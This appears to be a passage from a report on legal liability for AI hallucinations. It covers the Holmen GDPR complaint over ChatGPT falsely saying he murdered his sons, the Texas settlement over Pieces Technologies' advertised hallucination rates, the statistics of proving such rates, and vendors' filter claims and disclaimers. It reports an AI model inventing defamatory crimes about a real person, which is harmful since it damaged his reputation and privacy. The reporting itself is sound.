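Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that Holmen, with help from the digital rights group noyb, complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 and asked it to fine OpenAI.

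OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025), an incident database entry, classifies the answer about Holmen as actual harm, not just a risk, citing the damage to his privacy and reputation. An error that damages neither, such as a wrong film date, wouldn't qualify on that ground.

The complaint also raises the question of whether a filter can satisfy the accuracy duty. In an earlier case about a person's date of birth, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the data but could block certain prompts, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking may stop people from seeing a false statement, but it doesn't change what the model has learned.

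ChatGPT no longer repeats the murder story, a change noyb attributes to the chatbot's ability to search the web for information about people. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that noyb and Holmen still worry that the falsehood remains inside the model. Web search doesn't settle that concern, because it adds information to the model's input without changing what the model has stored.

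The Norwegian authority would first have to decide whether it can handle the case. Noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office isn't solely responsible for the product. No decision on the complaint appears to be public.

### The hallucination rate that Pieces advertised

In the United States, a company can face legal action over its accuracy claims even if nobody proves that an error injured a patient. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number.

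Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated and concluded that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. He alleged possible violations of the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* points out that this is a general consumer protection law, so Texas didn't need a special law on AI.

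The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces paid nothing, but it agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and ensure that hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. According to Holland & Knight (2024), it must clearly and conspicuously explain any accuracy metrics it advertises. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its error rate accurately.

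The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the rate was false, and it sets no precedent for other companies, but it does show which claim attracted a regulator's attention. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes a definition from the case that describes hallucination as output that is "incorrect or misleading". That definition covers every kind of error, so the advertised figure depended heavily on which errors counted as severe.

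### What a seller would need to show

A rate below 1 in 100,000 is hard to prove. If r is the claimed maximum rate and people find no severe errors in n randomly chosen summaries, the seller can be 95% confident in the claim when

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ about 3 / r

For Pieces's figure, n is about 300,000 summaries. Checking them at three minutes each would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. If the reviewers missed a quarter of the severe errors, they would need to check about 400,000. A seller could use a language model to check the summaries, but would then have to show how many severe errors the model misses.

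The number of errors also depends on whether the rate is per summary or per statement. Fierce Healthcare reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors. If the rate were per statement and each summary contained 20 statements, there would be about 1,080.

The seller of a hallucination filter has a further problem, because the number of errors that reach users depends on the customer's chatbot. A filter that catches 75% of ungrounded answers leaves errors in 1% of all answers if the chatbot's error rate is 4%, but in 5% if it is 20%. The seller can honestly state the share it caught in a test, but can't promise every customer the same final error rate. To support a claim about the filter, a seller would need to have ready:

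- its definition of a hallucination, including which inferences it allows
- the unit it counted, such as a claim, an answer or a whole document
- the share of hallucinations caught and the share of good answers flagged, at the same threshold
- the origin of the test answers, and whether their errors were natural or planted
- the number of examples that people checked, and the version of the filter they tested

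A regulator who doubted a figure would probably ask for most of the records on this list, and an injured person's lawyers could seek the same records through disclosure. Neither the Texas settlement nor the EU directive prescribes the list.

### What vendors claim and what they disclaim

Current claims about filters are more modest than those Pieces made, but they often omit information a buyer needs. When AWS launched its grounding check in 2024, it advertised that the check filtered over 75% of hallucinated responses in RAG and summarisation. That figure doesn't show how many correct answers the check also blocks, so a filter that blocked every answer would score 100%.

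| Product | Claim | Limit in the vendor's own material |
|---|---|---|
| AWS grounding check | Filters over 75% of hallucinated responses | The Classic tier doesn't support conversational use |
| AWS Automated Reasoning checks | Up to 99% accuracy | "Valid" covers only the parts of an answer that the system could translate |
| Microsoft's groundedness correction | Revises ungrounded content | Still a preview, and customers must keep their sources accurate |
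| IBM's Granite Guardian | Detects harmful content and ungrounded answers | Custom criteria need testing, and IBM trained and tested version 3.1 only on English |

The 99% figure needs the most explanation. An and colleagues' test showed that the check can get most of its verdicts wrong even if it almost never approves a wrong answer, so a buyer who read "99% accuracy" as the share of verdicts that are right could be badly misled. AWS publishes both the claim and the limits, but in different places, and most buyers will see the claim first. The Texas settlement was meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding by requiring Pieces to explain its metrics conspicuously.

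The legal terms rule out more than the technical limits do. Microsoft provides previews "as is" and excludes them from its service guarantees. IBM releases Granite Guardian under a free licence that also disclaims any warranty. Such terms can determine whether a hospital gets its money back from a vendor, but the directive doesn't let them limit what a manufacturer owes an injured patient. A hospital that puts its own name on a chatbot could count as its manufacturer and have to pay the patient in full, while its contract with the filter's vendor prevents it from recovering the money.
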